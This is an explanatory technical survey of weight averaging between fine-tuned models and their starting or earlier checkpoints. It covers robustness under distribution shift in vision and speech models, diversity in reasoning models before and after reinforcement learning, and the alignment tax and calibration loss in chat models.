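At mixing weights between about 0.45 and 0.75, the averaged model beats both the starting model and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on the shifted average. Giving the fine-tuned model a share of only 0.1 achieves 40% of its ImageNet gain and raises the shifted average by two points. Giving the starting model a share of 0.1 raises the shifted average by 2.6 points and ImageNet accuracy by half a point over the fine-tuned model alone.

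The best α is 0.6–0.7 for ImageNet, 0.5 for ImageNet-V2 and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the other four test sets. Using 0.5 for every set lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points compared with the best α for that set. For a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, the largest drop was 2.4 points, on ImageNet-A.

### What each published gain compares

The final version of the paper, which Wortsman and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022, gives headline gains of 4 to 6 percentage points under distribution shift over prior work, plus 1.6 points on ImageNet. These numbers match the difference between the even end-to-end mixture and the last-layer-tuned model, which is the kind of tuning that CLIP's creators had reported. Other baselines give quite different gains for the same mixture:

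- Against the end-to-end model that went into the mixture, the gain is 2.7 to 14.5 points under shift and 0.6 on ImageNet.
- Against the starting model, it is 0.4 to 9.0 points under shift and 10.2 on ImageNet.

For someone who has already fine-tuned a model, the comparison with that model matters most. The comparison with the starting model shows whether fine-tuning was worth doing at all for shifted data.

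Wortsman and colleagues also report gains of 2 to 23 points on six other shifts, this time over ordinary fine-tuning. They tuned only the last layer for the two video sets and every layer for the others. The wildlife scores are macro F1, which averages F1 over species so that rare species count as much as common ones, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Shifted test set | Starting model | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
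|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust (YouTube frames) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected small images) | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected small images) | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images, worst region) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras, new places) | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

Averaging recovered 23 of the 29 points of accuracy that fine-tuning lost on the YouTube frames. This gain is the largest in the table but the least useful in practice, because the original model was still six points better than the averaged one. On the last four sets, the averaged model beat both the original and fine-tuned models, although the gains were smaller.

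Averaging often helps on the reference data too. On seven ordinary image datasets, Wortsman and colleagues found that end-to-end tuning followed by averaging with α = 0.5 beat plain tuning by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Choosing the best α for each dataset raised the gains to between 0.8 and 3.3 points. With very little fine-tuning data, the best mixture is closer to the starting model. In their last-layer experiments, tuning on one example per class produced a classifier worse than the original, and the best α was small but rose with more examples.

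The results for other pre-trained models are less uniform. After fine-tuning, ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP, scored 88.2% on ImageNet and 75.0% on the shifted average. An even mixture raised the shifted average to 78.4% but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 86.3%, whereas α = 0.75 gave 87.9% on ImageNet and 77.5% on the shifted average. Before fine-tuning, BASIC-L, another Google model, already had a high shifted average of 84.1%. Fine-tuning lowered this to 76.3%, and the even mixture brought it back to 83.4%.

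### Can better training settings do the same job?

Wortsman and colleagues found that gentler fine-tuning did not match weight averaging on the smaller CLIP model. Lower learning rates, shorter training, early stopping and a penalty on moving away from the starting weights all gave results below the WiSE-FT curve. The learning rate still had a large effect on robustness. Two runs of ten epochs with learning rates ten times apart differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift, so anyone tuning the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy would barely notice the difference.

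An exponential moving average of the weights was the exception. If the running average begins at the starting weights $\theta_0$, then after T steps

$$\bar\theta_T=\beta^T\theta_0+(1-\beta^T)\,\bar\theta_{\text{run}}$$

where β is now the decay rate of the running average and $\bar\theta_{\text{run}}$ is a weighted mean of the weights during fine-tuning. This is exactly WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T, so it is no surprise that varying the decay rate traced out the same curve. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, the starting model keeps a share of 37%. With 50,000 steps its share drops below 1%, and with β = 0.999 it is negligible even after 10,000. A running average therefore restores the starting model's abilities only if it is slow enough, or the run short enough, for the starting weights to remain in it. WiSE-FT is easier to control because α can change after training.

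### Bird species outside the training set

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested averaging on a newer and larger CLIP-style model, DFN5B ViT-H/14. They fine-tuned it on CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, and tested it on 348 categories from another bird collection, NABirds, that don't appear in CUB-200. One of their measures, P1, is the percentage of images for which the model ranks the caption with the right name first, as in "a photo of a Kentucky Warbler". Another, P3, replaces the name with a list of visible features, as in "a bird with black crown, bright yellow underparts". P3 is much harder because many birds share features.

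For a model fine-tuned on names only, the scores were:

| α | CUB-200 P1 | CUB-200 P3 | NABirds P1 | NABirds P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 82.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 83.6 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 36.0 | 82.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 33.6 | 78.1 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 31.1 | 71.6 | 13.7 |

Fine-tuning raised P1 by two points on the target species and lowered it by eleven on the unfamiliar ones. Averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights equally raised NABirds P1 from 71.6 to 82.3 and slightly improved the target score. The starting model already scored 82.9 on NABirds, so averaging recovered lost accuracy there without exceeding the starting model's. Giving the fine-tuned weights a share of 0.25 kept nine-tenths of the gain in CUB-200 P1 with no loss on NABirds.

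When the training captions included features as well as names, the even mixture outperformed both original models on NABirds P3, scoring 17.0 compared with 13.9 for the starting model and 15.1 for the fine-tuned one. Each result comes from one model and one training run, so differences of a point or less could easily be noise, but the recovery of over ten points is too large to be noise.

Developers usually pick the checkpoint with the best score on the target task, so they would have missed the loss. Onda and colleagues also followed six pre-trained models through training on ImageNet, with four training methods, and measured P3 on three unfamiliar collections of birds and butterflies. In 65 of the 72 combinations, P3 peaked before the checkpoint with the best target score.

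### A speech recogniser with nothing to recover

Gündüz (2026) found no benefit from averaging in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*. Gündüz used LoRA to fine-tune OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 on 875 hours of Turkish audio, then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones at α = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. On the main held-out set, each step towards the original weights raised the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

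That set is not much of a test of distribution shift, however. Its clips were new to the model, but they came from a corpus that also supplied training data. The original Whisper had an error rate of 20.28% on it and the fine-tuned model 17.06%, so the fine-tuned model was better at this kind of audio. On FLEURS, a set of read speech excluded from the training data, the two models were almost level, at 8.26% and 8.34%, and their weighted average with α = 0.7 scored 8.32%. Fine-tuning had not clearly reduced accuracy there, so averaging had little lost accuracy to recover.

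The sweep also stopped at 0.7. A smaller share for the original, such as 0.1, might have behaved differently, but errors rose steadily, so there is no particular reason to expect a gain. Averaging three checkpoints from the fine-tuning run did better than the single best checkpoint, with 17.01% on the main set and 8.16% on FLEURS.

An earlier model from the same project would have been a much better candidate. It was a fine-tuned version of the smaller Whisper turbo and came first on three boards of a public Turkish leaderboard. A different team then tested it on FLEURS recordings under 20 conditions, including background noise and audio compression. Its average error rate was 13.49%, compared with 10.92% for the original turbo model.

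At that stage, Gündüz averaged the leaderboard model with another fine-tune descended from it, not with the original model. The average scored 13.13%, about the same as the better of the two models (13.11%). Both had moved away from the original, so averaging them could not bring the weights back toward it.

The project's own tests had missed the damage. On 120 clips from the same sources as the training data, a later fine-tune had a lower error rate than the original turbo (7.52% against 8.00%), but on the other team's recordings its error rate was higher (12.24% against 10.92%). A much larger sample from the same sources wouldn't have fixed this. Gündüz therefore recommends keeping at least one test set that somebody else produced independently of the training data.

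Even an independent set can hide differences between kinds of shift. In a parallel experiment on Kazakh, Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Errors rose by 4.0 points on podcasts but fell by 5.7 points on parliamentary speeches, which sound more like read speech.

### How good must the starting model be?

The bird model and the speech recogniser suggest that averaging can restore accuracy on shifted data only if the starting model already has some useful ability on that data. The table compares the even mixture with its parents for each image result, in points, to make the pattern clearer. All rows except NABirds come from Wortsman and colleagues' end-to-end or last-layer results above.

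| Shifted test | Starting model's lead over fine-tuned | Mixture's gain over fine-tuned | Mixture's gain over better parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube frames | +29.3 | +23.2 | −6.1 |
| ImageNet-A | +12.2 | +14.5 | +2.3 |
| NABirds P1 (names only) | +11.4 | +10.7 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | +3.0 | +6.8 | +3.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −3.4 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FMoW, worst region | −22.2 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| iWildCam | −24.4 | +6.2 | +6.2 |

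The large gains over the fine-tuned model occur where the starting model was much more accurate than it. In those cases, the starting model can match or beat the averaged model, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary for that kind of input.

The last two rows don't fit a strict version of the condition, because averaging helped even though the starting model was poor at satellite and wildlife images. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result on iWildCam. Its smaller starting model, CLIP ViT-B/16, scored only 12.7 on the shifted wildlife test before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models did better on their own than when averaged with α = 0.5.

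On DomainNet, which has pictures of the same objects in different styles, the starting model was strong, and averaging improved all the fine-tuned models. After end-to-end tuning on photographs, the equal-weight average scored 68.9% on clip art, sketches and paintings, compared with 65.8% for the starting model. After tuning on sketches, it scored 75.2% on the other styles, compared with 72.8%.

The two iWildCam experiments use different model sizes and training recipes, and they report different versions of the F1 score. Either the model size or the recipe could explain the conflict, but neither paper tests these explanations. A weak starting score is therefore a warning but not conclusive. A model can be bad at naming animals from captions and still contain visual features that help once it has learned the categories.

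Someone with a few hundred labelled examples of the shifted data can score the starting model on them before averaging. If it scores above the fine-tuned model or close to it, averaging will probably help. If it scores far below, it makes sense to try high values of α first, because an even split gives half the weight to a model that can barely do the task.

### Newer training methods and language models

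Several recent methods try to preserve robustness during fine-tuning, which could make averaging afterwards unnecessary. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces one of them, DiVE, and tests it with and without averaging on ImageNet. Averaging raised accuracy under distribution shift from 63.2% to 63.5% and ImageNet accuracy from 82.5% to 82.6%. On other image tasks the model had not trained for, it raised accuracy from 63.7% to 64.6%. These gains are small compared with those for ordinary fine-tuning, presumably because DiVE had lost less robustness. They may also understate what averaging could do, since α was chosen by accuracy on held-out ImageNet data, which tends to favour the fine-tuned model.

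The evidence for language models is more indirect. The animal-sound model built on Llama, described earlier, did much better on unfamiliar species after averaging, and Dang and colleagues used AIME problems to test a model tuned on general reasoning data. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) uses a Qwen model that turns text and video into embeddings for search. It aims to make the model sensitive to time in videos while keeping its general search ability, so general search serves as the shifted data.

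Plain fine-tuning followed by WiSE-FT gave a range of compromises between time-sensitive and general search. The paper's own method adds one loss term that separates pairs of items the model should tell apart and another that keeps the model's embeddings close to the original ones. Among models with equal general search scores, WiSE-FT did worse than this method on all but one time-sensitive test when all the weights were trained. With LoRA, it matched one variant of the method but did worse than the main one.

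A further experiment trained a model with only the pair-separating loss term and then averaged its weights with the original model's. The result was about the same as training with both terms. Averaging could therefore replace the term that protects old abilities, though it requires choosing α. The pair-separating term was still needed to teach the new skill, and it accounted for the method's advantage over plain fine-tuning with WiSE-FT.

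## Averaging an early and a late checkpoint of a reasoning model

An early checkpoint is a good candidate to average with a fully trained reasoning model because it still gives varied answers. Dang and colleagues tested this kind of averaging on two small models and one with seven billion weights. They also tested whether the average is a better starting point for reinforcement learning (RL).

### Two small models trained for ten epochs

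Dang and colleagues trained the two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with the ten epochs of SFT described earlier, on 30,000 reworded MetaMath problems. For Gemma on GSM8K, one epoch took 171 training steps and the whole run took 1,710. They averaged each later checkpoint they saved with the one from the end of the first epoch, not with the pre-trained model, using α = 0.5.

With SFT alone, Pass@1 improved almost throughout the run, but Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked much earlier. With averaging, both Pass@1 and Pass@k on GSM8K rose steadily as the late parent trained for longer, and the average at the end of the run beat the final checkpoint on both. Averaging therefore makes it easier to decide when to stop training, because one can train for as long as Pass@1 improves and then average. The best stopping point for SFT alone depends on how many answers people will sample.

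Dang and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 0.9. They found a range of mixtures that beat the final checkpoint on Pass@1 and the early one on Pass@k, where each had been the stronger of the two. An even split generally worked well on their datasets, so they used it for the other experiments.

The histograms of per-problem error explain the gain in Pass@k. Longer SFT lowered the mean error but raised the variance across problems, whereas averaging lowered both. The mean and the variance both limit Pass@k in the bound derived earlier.

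### Choosing one answer from many

When software can't check the answers, one of the k samples has to be chosen another way. Dang and colleagues tried taking a majority vote and taking the solution that a reward model scored highest. The reward model, a separate model trained to score solutions, was an existing one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

On MATH500, a test of 500 problems from MATH, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final SFT checkpoint, and its lead grew with the number of samples. If those are percentage points, the averaged model solved 25 to 35 more problems, which is probably more than sampling noise would explain.

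Varied answers can make a vote more accurate even when Pass@1 doesn't change. Suppose one model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote over many samples will nearly always pick the wrong answer. A second model is also right 40% of the time, but it spreads its errors over four wrong answers at 15% each, so the correct answer nearly always wins. More samples make each of these outcomes more likely, which may be why the gap widened with k.

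### A larger model on competition problems

The small models were trained and tested on similar problems. For a broader test, Dang and colleagues used the five-epoch run of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned earlier, which was trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset whose solutions come from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested on AIME 2024, sampling 40 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.7.

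In this run, Pass@16 and Pass@32 began to grow more slowly but never fell. Dang and colleagues chose the third-epoch checkpoint to average with the final one because the slowdown began there. Averaging the two improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k.

On a 30-problem test, each problem is worth 3.3 points of Pass@k, so solving one extra problem can look like a real improvement. The AIME results also guided the choice of which checkpoint to average with, which tends to inflate the averaged model's score on that test. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have other limitations at larger scale.

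### What reinforcement learning needs from its starting model

Many developers follow SFT with RL. Most of the experiments below use the RL algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each training question, the model writes a group of responses, and software gives each a score of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

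If every answer in a group has the same score, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability ρ, the chance that a group of G answers contains both correct and incorrect ones is

$$1-\rho^G-(1-\rho)^G$$

Models A and B from the section on measuring diversity show how much this can matter. Model A solves six of its ten problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four, while Model B solves every problem with probability 0.5. In groups of eight, Model A produces a mixed group 57% of the time on the problems it can solve and never on the others, or 34% of the time overall. Model B does so 99% of the time. Model A has a slightly higher Pass@1 (0.54 against 0.50), but Model B can learn from nearly three times as many groups.

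Dang and colleagues ran GRPO on another 30,000 reworded questions, with Gemma on GSM8K and Qwen on MATH. They compared three starting points: the final SFT checkpoint, an earlier one with the highest Pass@4, and the average of the two. RL improved Pass@1 slowly from the final checkpoint. It worked better from the earlier checkpoint and best from the average, which reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than either of the others. They attribute this to the average succeeding often enough to provide useful examples while still having some chance of success on many different problems.

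The averaged model started RL with a higher Pass@1 than the final checkpoint, which explains part of its lead. Its Pass@1 also rose faster during RL, so the higher starting point can't explain the whole lead.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) gives some direct evidence about mixed groups. It compares two training sets of equal size drawn from one pool of correct solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar ones. Before RL, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on the varied set was slightly less accurate on 64 maths questions than one trained on the similar set, but it produced mixed groups of eight on 35 of the questions, compared with 30 for the other model.

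A difference of five questions could easily be chance. Zhang, Wu and Li found a much clearer difference in a separate experiment on puzzles. After identical RL, the model that started from varied solutions had a Pass@8 16.9 points higher on types of puzzle that were absent from its SFT data. It solved 1,133 puzzles that the other model missed, and missed only 53 that the other model solved. Because the experiment changed the training data and did not average weights, its results support the reasoning behind the averaging experiment but don't replicate that experiment.

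### Two theorems about equally good answers

RL is bad at creating diversity, so diversity may also have to come from the starting model. When Dang and colleagues continued training Qwen checkpoints with another RL algorithm, PPO, Pass@1 kept improving, but Pass@k for larger k could still fall. They analyse a much simpler case to show why RL might reduce diversity.

The simple case is a bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. There are K good answers with reward 1 and one bad answer with reward 0. Each answer has a score, and softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution called the policy. At each step, the learner samples an answer from the policy, receives the reward and adjusts the scores.

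By their first theorem, a policy trained with GRPO or with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, ends up putting all its probability on a single good answer, even though the others are equally good. This holds when the steps are small enough and nothing penalises the policy for moving away from where it began.

In GRPO, this happens because the more common correct answer gets more credit. Suppose a group of four samples contains one correct answer twice, another correct answer once, and a wrong answer once. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct sample is 0.25 above it, and the answer that appeared twice gets twice the boost. More probable answers appear more often, so small early leads tend to grow.

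REINFORCE has a similar bias while the bad answer is still common. The expected gain in a good answer's score is proportional to its probability times the probability of the bad answer. If two good answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the bad one has 0.2, their expected gains are proportional to 0.10 and 0.06.

The proof has a gap, however. It shows that the average of $e^u$ is above 1, where u is the change in the leading answer's advantage over a rival, and concludes that the average of $e^{-u}$ is below 1. That doesn't follow. The problem is easiest to see for REINFORCE once the bad answer has disappeared and two good ones remain, with probabilities p and 1 − p. With step size η, sampling the first widens the gap between their scores by 2η(1 − p), and sampling the second narrows it by 2ηp. The average change is

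$$p\cdot 2\eta(1-p)-(1-p)\cdot 2\eta p=0$$

So the gap is a fair random walk. It moves far in both directions and always returns eventually, so the policy never settles permanently on one answer. But the policy changes very slowly when one answer dominates, so it spends nearly all its time in that state. At almost any point late in training, its diversity is gone, although the favoured answer can change. For GRPO, the lead grows on average, so one would expect permanent collapse even without this step of the proof.

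The second theorem adds a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It states that if REINFORCE converges under this penalty, the good answers keep the same proportions relative to each other as at the start. With penalty strength β, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

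$$p^*_i\;\propto\;p_{0,i}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where $p_{0,i}$ is the initial probability of answer i and $r_i$ is its reward. All good answers have the same reward, so all of them grow by the same factor. Suppose two good answers start at 50% and 10%, the bad one starts at 40%, and β is 0.5. The final probabilities are about 76%, 15% and 8%. The bad answer has shrunk, but the first good answer is still five times as likely as the second. RL of this kind can't make the good answers more evenly balanced than SFT left them, which is a reason to restore diversity before RL begins.

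The theorems don't by themselves imply that Pass@k falls, because in the bandit a policy that has collapsed onto one good answer is right every time. The harm would have to come from applying what the model learned to other questions, where its one remaining method may fail and an abandoned method would have worked. The bandit has only one question, so we can't tell from it how often that happens.

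### Does accuracy after SFT predict accuracy after RL?

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found almost no relationship between a model's accuracy before and after RL, so the most accurate SFT model is not necessarily the best one to start from. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the GSM8K training data, one clean and the rest with planted errors, then ran the same GRPO training on every model. The errors were of six kinds, such as miscalculated sums or missing steps, and affected between 10% and 100% of the examples.

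After SFT, average Pass@2 was 43.61% with clean data and 13.80% when all the examples had errors. After RL, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. The correlation between accuracy before and after RL was between −0.06 and 0 for every Pass@k measured, from k = 1 to k = 32.

The final scores hardly differed, which helps explain the low correlation. Even the worst corrupted version finished only 1.83 points below the clean one, so ordinary variation between runs could hide a weak relationship. Misra and colleagues also trained until performance stopped improving, while Dang and colleagues were interested in how much RL achieves with limited data. A better starting model could need much less training and still reach the same final score. But the result suggests that the averaged model's higher Pass@1 before RL is not what makes it a good starting point.

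Some SFT was still necessary, as RL alone reached a Pass@2 of 35.00%. SFT on eight simple addition examples before RL, formatted correctly but with wrong sums, raised this to 69.30%, well above the 60.71% from SFT on the clean GSM8K solutions followed by RL. Scoring accepted only answers in a strict format, so the model probably learned mostly the format from SFT.

Eight examples with correct sums gave only 60.93%. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach better than correct ones, so the eight-point difference may be largely luck. However, nearly all the other sets of addition examples, which had up to 256 each, also beat all 361 GSM8K versions. Very light SFT may therefore be an alternative to averaging before RL. Dang and colleagues found that an early checkpoint was a worse starting point for RL than the average, but that checkpoint had already trained on thousands of full solutions. Neither paper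 compares averaging with SFT on a handful of examples.

Models with similar scores after SFT can also diverge during RL. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models as agents that type commands into a terminal and read the output. Ordinary SFT for agents trains the model to predict only the agent's text. Their variant also trains it to predict the terminal's output, using the same 50,000 recorded sessions. They then ran identical GRPO from both versions and tested them on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts per task.

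| Model and SFT method | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 after SFT | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, agent's text only | 4.5% | 5.6% | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| 4B, terminal output too | 4.4% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8B, agent's text only | 9.2% | 12.3% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| 8B, terminal output too | 7.9% | 11.0% | 22.5% | 27.0% |

For the larger model, RL raised Pass@1 by 3.1 points from both starting versions. Pass@16 rose by 4.5 points when RL started from the version that had learned to predict the output, but fell by 1.1 points when it started from the other. The output-predicting version was therefore the better starting point for anyone who would sample many attempts, even though its scores were lower before RL.

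The standard errors are about half a point for Pass@1 and 1.2 to 1.4 points for Pass@16, so the smaller model's difference in Pass@16 is well within the noise. These errors don't include variation between training runs. The smaller model's lead in Pass@1 seems more reliable, and it also appeared on a separate set of 225 code-editing tasks, where the scores after RL were 13.9% and 9.7%.

The versions that had learned to predict the output also kept more entropy during RL, meaning they spread probability over more possible next tokens. The extra variety was mostly in the later parts of commands, such as options and file paths. Raising the other 8B model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.64 gave it the same entropy but changed no Pass@k score by more than 0.7 points. So the amount of randomness doesn't explain the advantage, and it matters more which alternatives still get probability.

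Two further studies found that too much SFT was harmful. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a three-billion-weight model for wireless signal mathematics and got noticeably worse accuracy when RL started from the final SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one. The loss on held-out examples had risen from a minimum of about 0.68 to 0.71, which would have been a warning sign.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, used averaging to repair the damage done by long supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-weight model, on maths data for 2 or 32 epochs. Pass@1 on MATH-500 was almost the same, at 15.2% and 15.8%, but the gap between Pass@k and Pass@1 was 15.3 points after 2 epochs and 11.2 after 32, and average token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. The 32-epoch model then gained much less from RL, and its weights moved less during RL even though its gradients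 were larger.

To repair the overtrained model, they first average it with the base model, typically at α = 0.5, which restored most of the lost entropy and kept much of the skill from SFT. They then find the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident tokens and reset them to their base-model values, which amounts to using α = 0 for a small part of the network. With both steps, RL improved the overtrained models on maths and agent tasks. On tasks unlike the training data, the repaired models beat the moderately trained one.

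This is the closest support for the RL result of Dang and colleagues, and it comes from a larger model. However, the averaging used the base model instead of an early checkpoint. Training for 32 epochs is also an extreme case, and because of the additional reset, the result can't be attributed to averaging alone.

### Averaging two models after reinforcement learning

Averaging can also combine two RL-trained models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) started two RL runs from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. The first used ordinary GRPO and produced the model with the better Pass@1, while the second trained directly for a high Pass@8. They tested weighted averages of the two models on 454 LiveCodeBench programming problems, with 200 samples per problem. Here α is the share of the model trained for Pass@8, since neither model is an earlier version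 of the other.

The mixtures traced a smooth curve between the two models on a plot of Pass@1 against Pass@100. The difference between Pass@100 and Pass@1, which measures how much a model gains from repeated sampling, was largest for intermediate mixtures. One sweep over α therefore gives a range of compromises without further RL, and someone can choose among them based on how many samples they can draw.

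They also tried extrapolation, which uses values of α below 0 or above 1. The formula stays the same, but the result lies beyond one of the two models instead of between them. A weight that is 0.20 in the first model and 0.60 in the second becomes 0.80 at α = 1.5 and 0 at α = −0.5. Extrapolating slightly beyond either model was still useful, but at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 both Pass@1 and Pass@100 were worse.

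Different mixtures solved partly different sets of problems, so Zheng and colleagues also split the sampling budget among several of them. To see why this can help, suppose one model solves the first of two problems with probability 0.02 and never solves the second, while another model never solves the first and solves the second with probability 0.02. The average Pass@200 is 49% with 200 samples per problem from either model alone, and 87% with 100 samples from each.

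Zheng and colleagues compared pools of five mixtures, at 200 samples each, with 1,000 samples from one of the two original models. The pools did better from about ten samples upwards, and at 1,000 samples they led by 3.5% on all problems and 5.4% on the hard ones. A pool that included one extrapolated model, at α = −0.2, did about half a percent better on hard problems than a pool of ordinary mixtures. A pool takes no more samples than a single model, but it requires running several networks instead of one. Zheng and colleagues describe this experiment as supporting evidence because the two original models differed in training time as well as in objective.

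Their main experiment is better controlled, though it concerns a different trade-off. They trained models with 32 billion weights to write programs, with rewards based on either small tests or the full set of tests. Small tests let slow programs pass. The model trained on them tended to write correct but slow programs, while the one trained on all the tests wrote faster programs that were more often wrong. The two models' overall success rates on hard problems were nearly the same.

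Raising α, the share given to the model trained on all the tests, from 0 to 1 gradually replaced timeouts with wrong answers. The same trend continued outside that range, and the success rate stayed nearly flat from −0.5 to 1.5. At α = 2, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as those from the model trained on all the tests. At more extreme values, the models often ran out of tokens before producing a usable answer. A seven-billion-parameter version broke down at less extreme values, so the safe range for extrapolation has to be measured for each model.

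In this experiment too, a pool of five models that included extrapolated ones beat the best single model on hard problems, by 3.3% at Pass@250. That figure is optimistic because Zheng and colleagues chose the pool using the same problems. When they chose pools on one set of hard problems and tested them on a newer set, the pools helped only with large numbers of samples and submissions.

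## Averaging a chat model with its base model

Developers rarely publish early checkpoints of their chat models, but many publish the base model. Someone who downloads a chat model can therefore usually average it only with the base model, which has had no post-training. These two models are further apart than in most of the cases so far, because post-training often combines SFT with several rounds of reinforcement learning. In this section, α is the chat model's share of the average.

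### The alignment tax

Many developers finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Models often lose other abilities in the process, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured this tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion weights. The researchers tuned the model on conversations and then applied RLHF. In their main version of RLHF, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, trains on the one with the highest reward, and repeats. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept dropping. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then dropped too.

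Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the loss of abilities, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA, and averaging the models from before and after RLHF. All of them sacrificed some reward to preserve other abilities, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Another remedy is to mix pre-training text into the RLHF data, but even with four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data, this beat averaging only on reading comprehension. They suspect that the added text is too small a part of the 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens to cover every ability.

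The best mix of the two models differed by layer. When they averaged only the first eight of the 26 layers and kept the RLHF weights in the rest, both the reward and the language scores improved. They therefore split the network into three parts and gave each part its own mix, keeping the average mix fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Splitting the network into six or nine parts did slightly worse than three, probably because of overfitting.

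Their recommended α of 0.2 makes more sense as the share of the earlier model, which would be α = 0.8 here. Their formula defines α as the share of the RLHF model, but then 0.2 would discard four-fifths of what RLHF changed, and they report no loss of reward at that setting.

Their earlier model had also already learned to hold a conversation. A base model hasn't, so averaging with it puts more at risk.

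### What instruction tuning does to confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

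Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 27 right (45%), and answers another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right (50%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.27.

Hu and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions in 14 subjects.

| Model | Base accuracy | Chat accuracy | Base ECE | Chat ECE |
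|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Post-training raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others, but it worsened calibration for all of them. Gemma-3-27B lost less than two points of accuracy, while its calibration error grew about twelvefold.

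*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also found that instruction tuning makes a model's output less varied and its predictions of text worse. In some model families the effect was larger in larger models, but in Gemma 3 the calibration error of the chat models shrank with size.

A developer who does the fine-tuning can prevent part of the damage. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. Someone who has only the released models cannot use this method.

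### Mixtures that beat both parents

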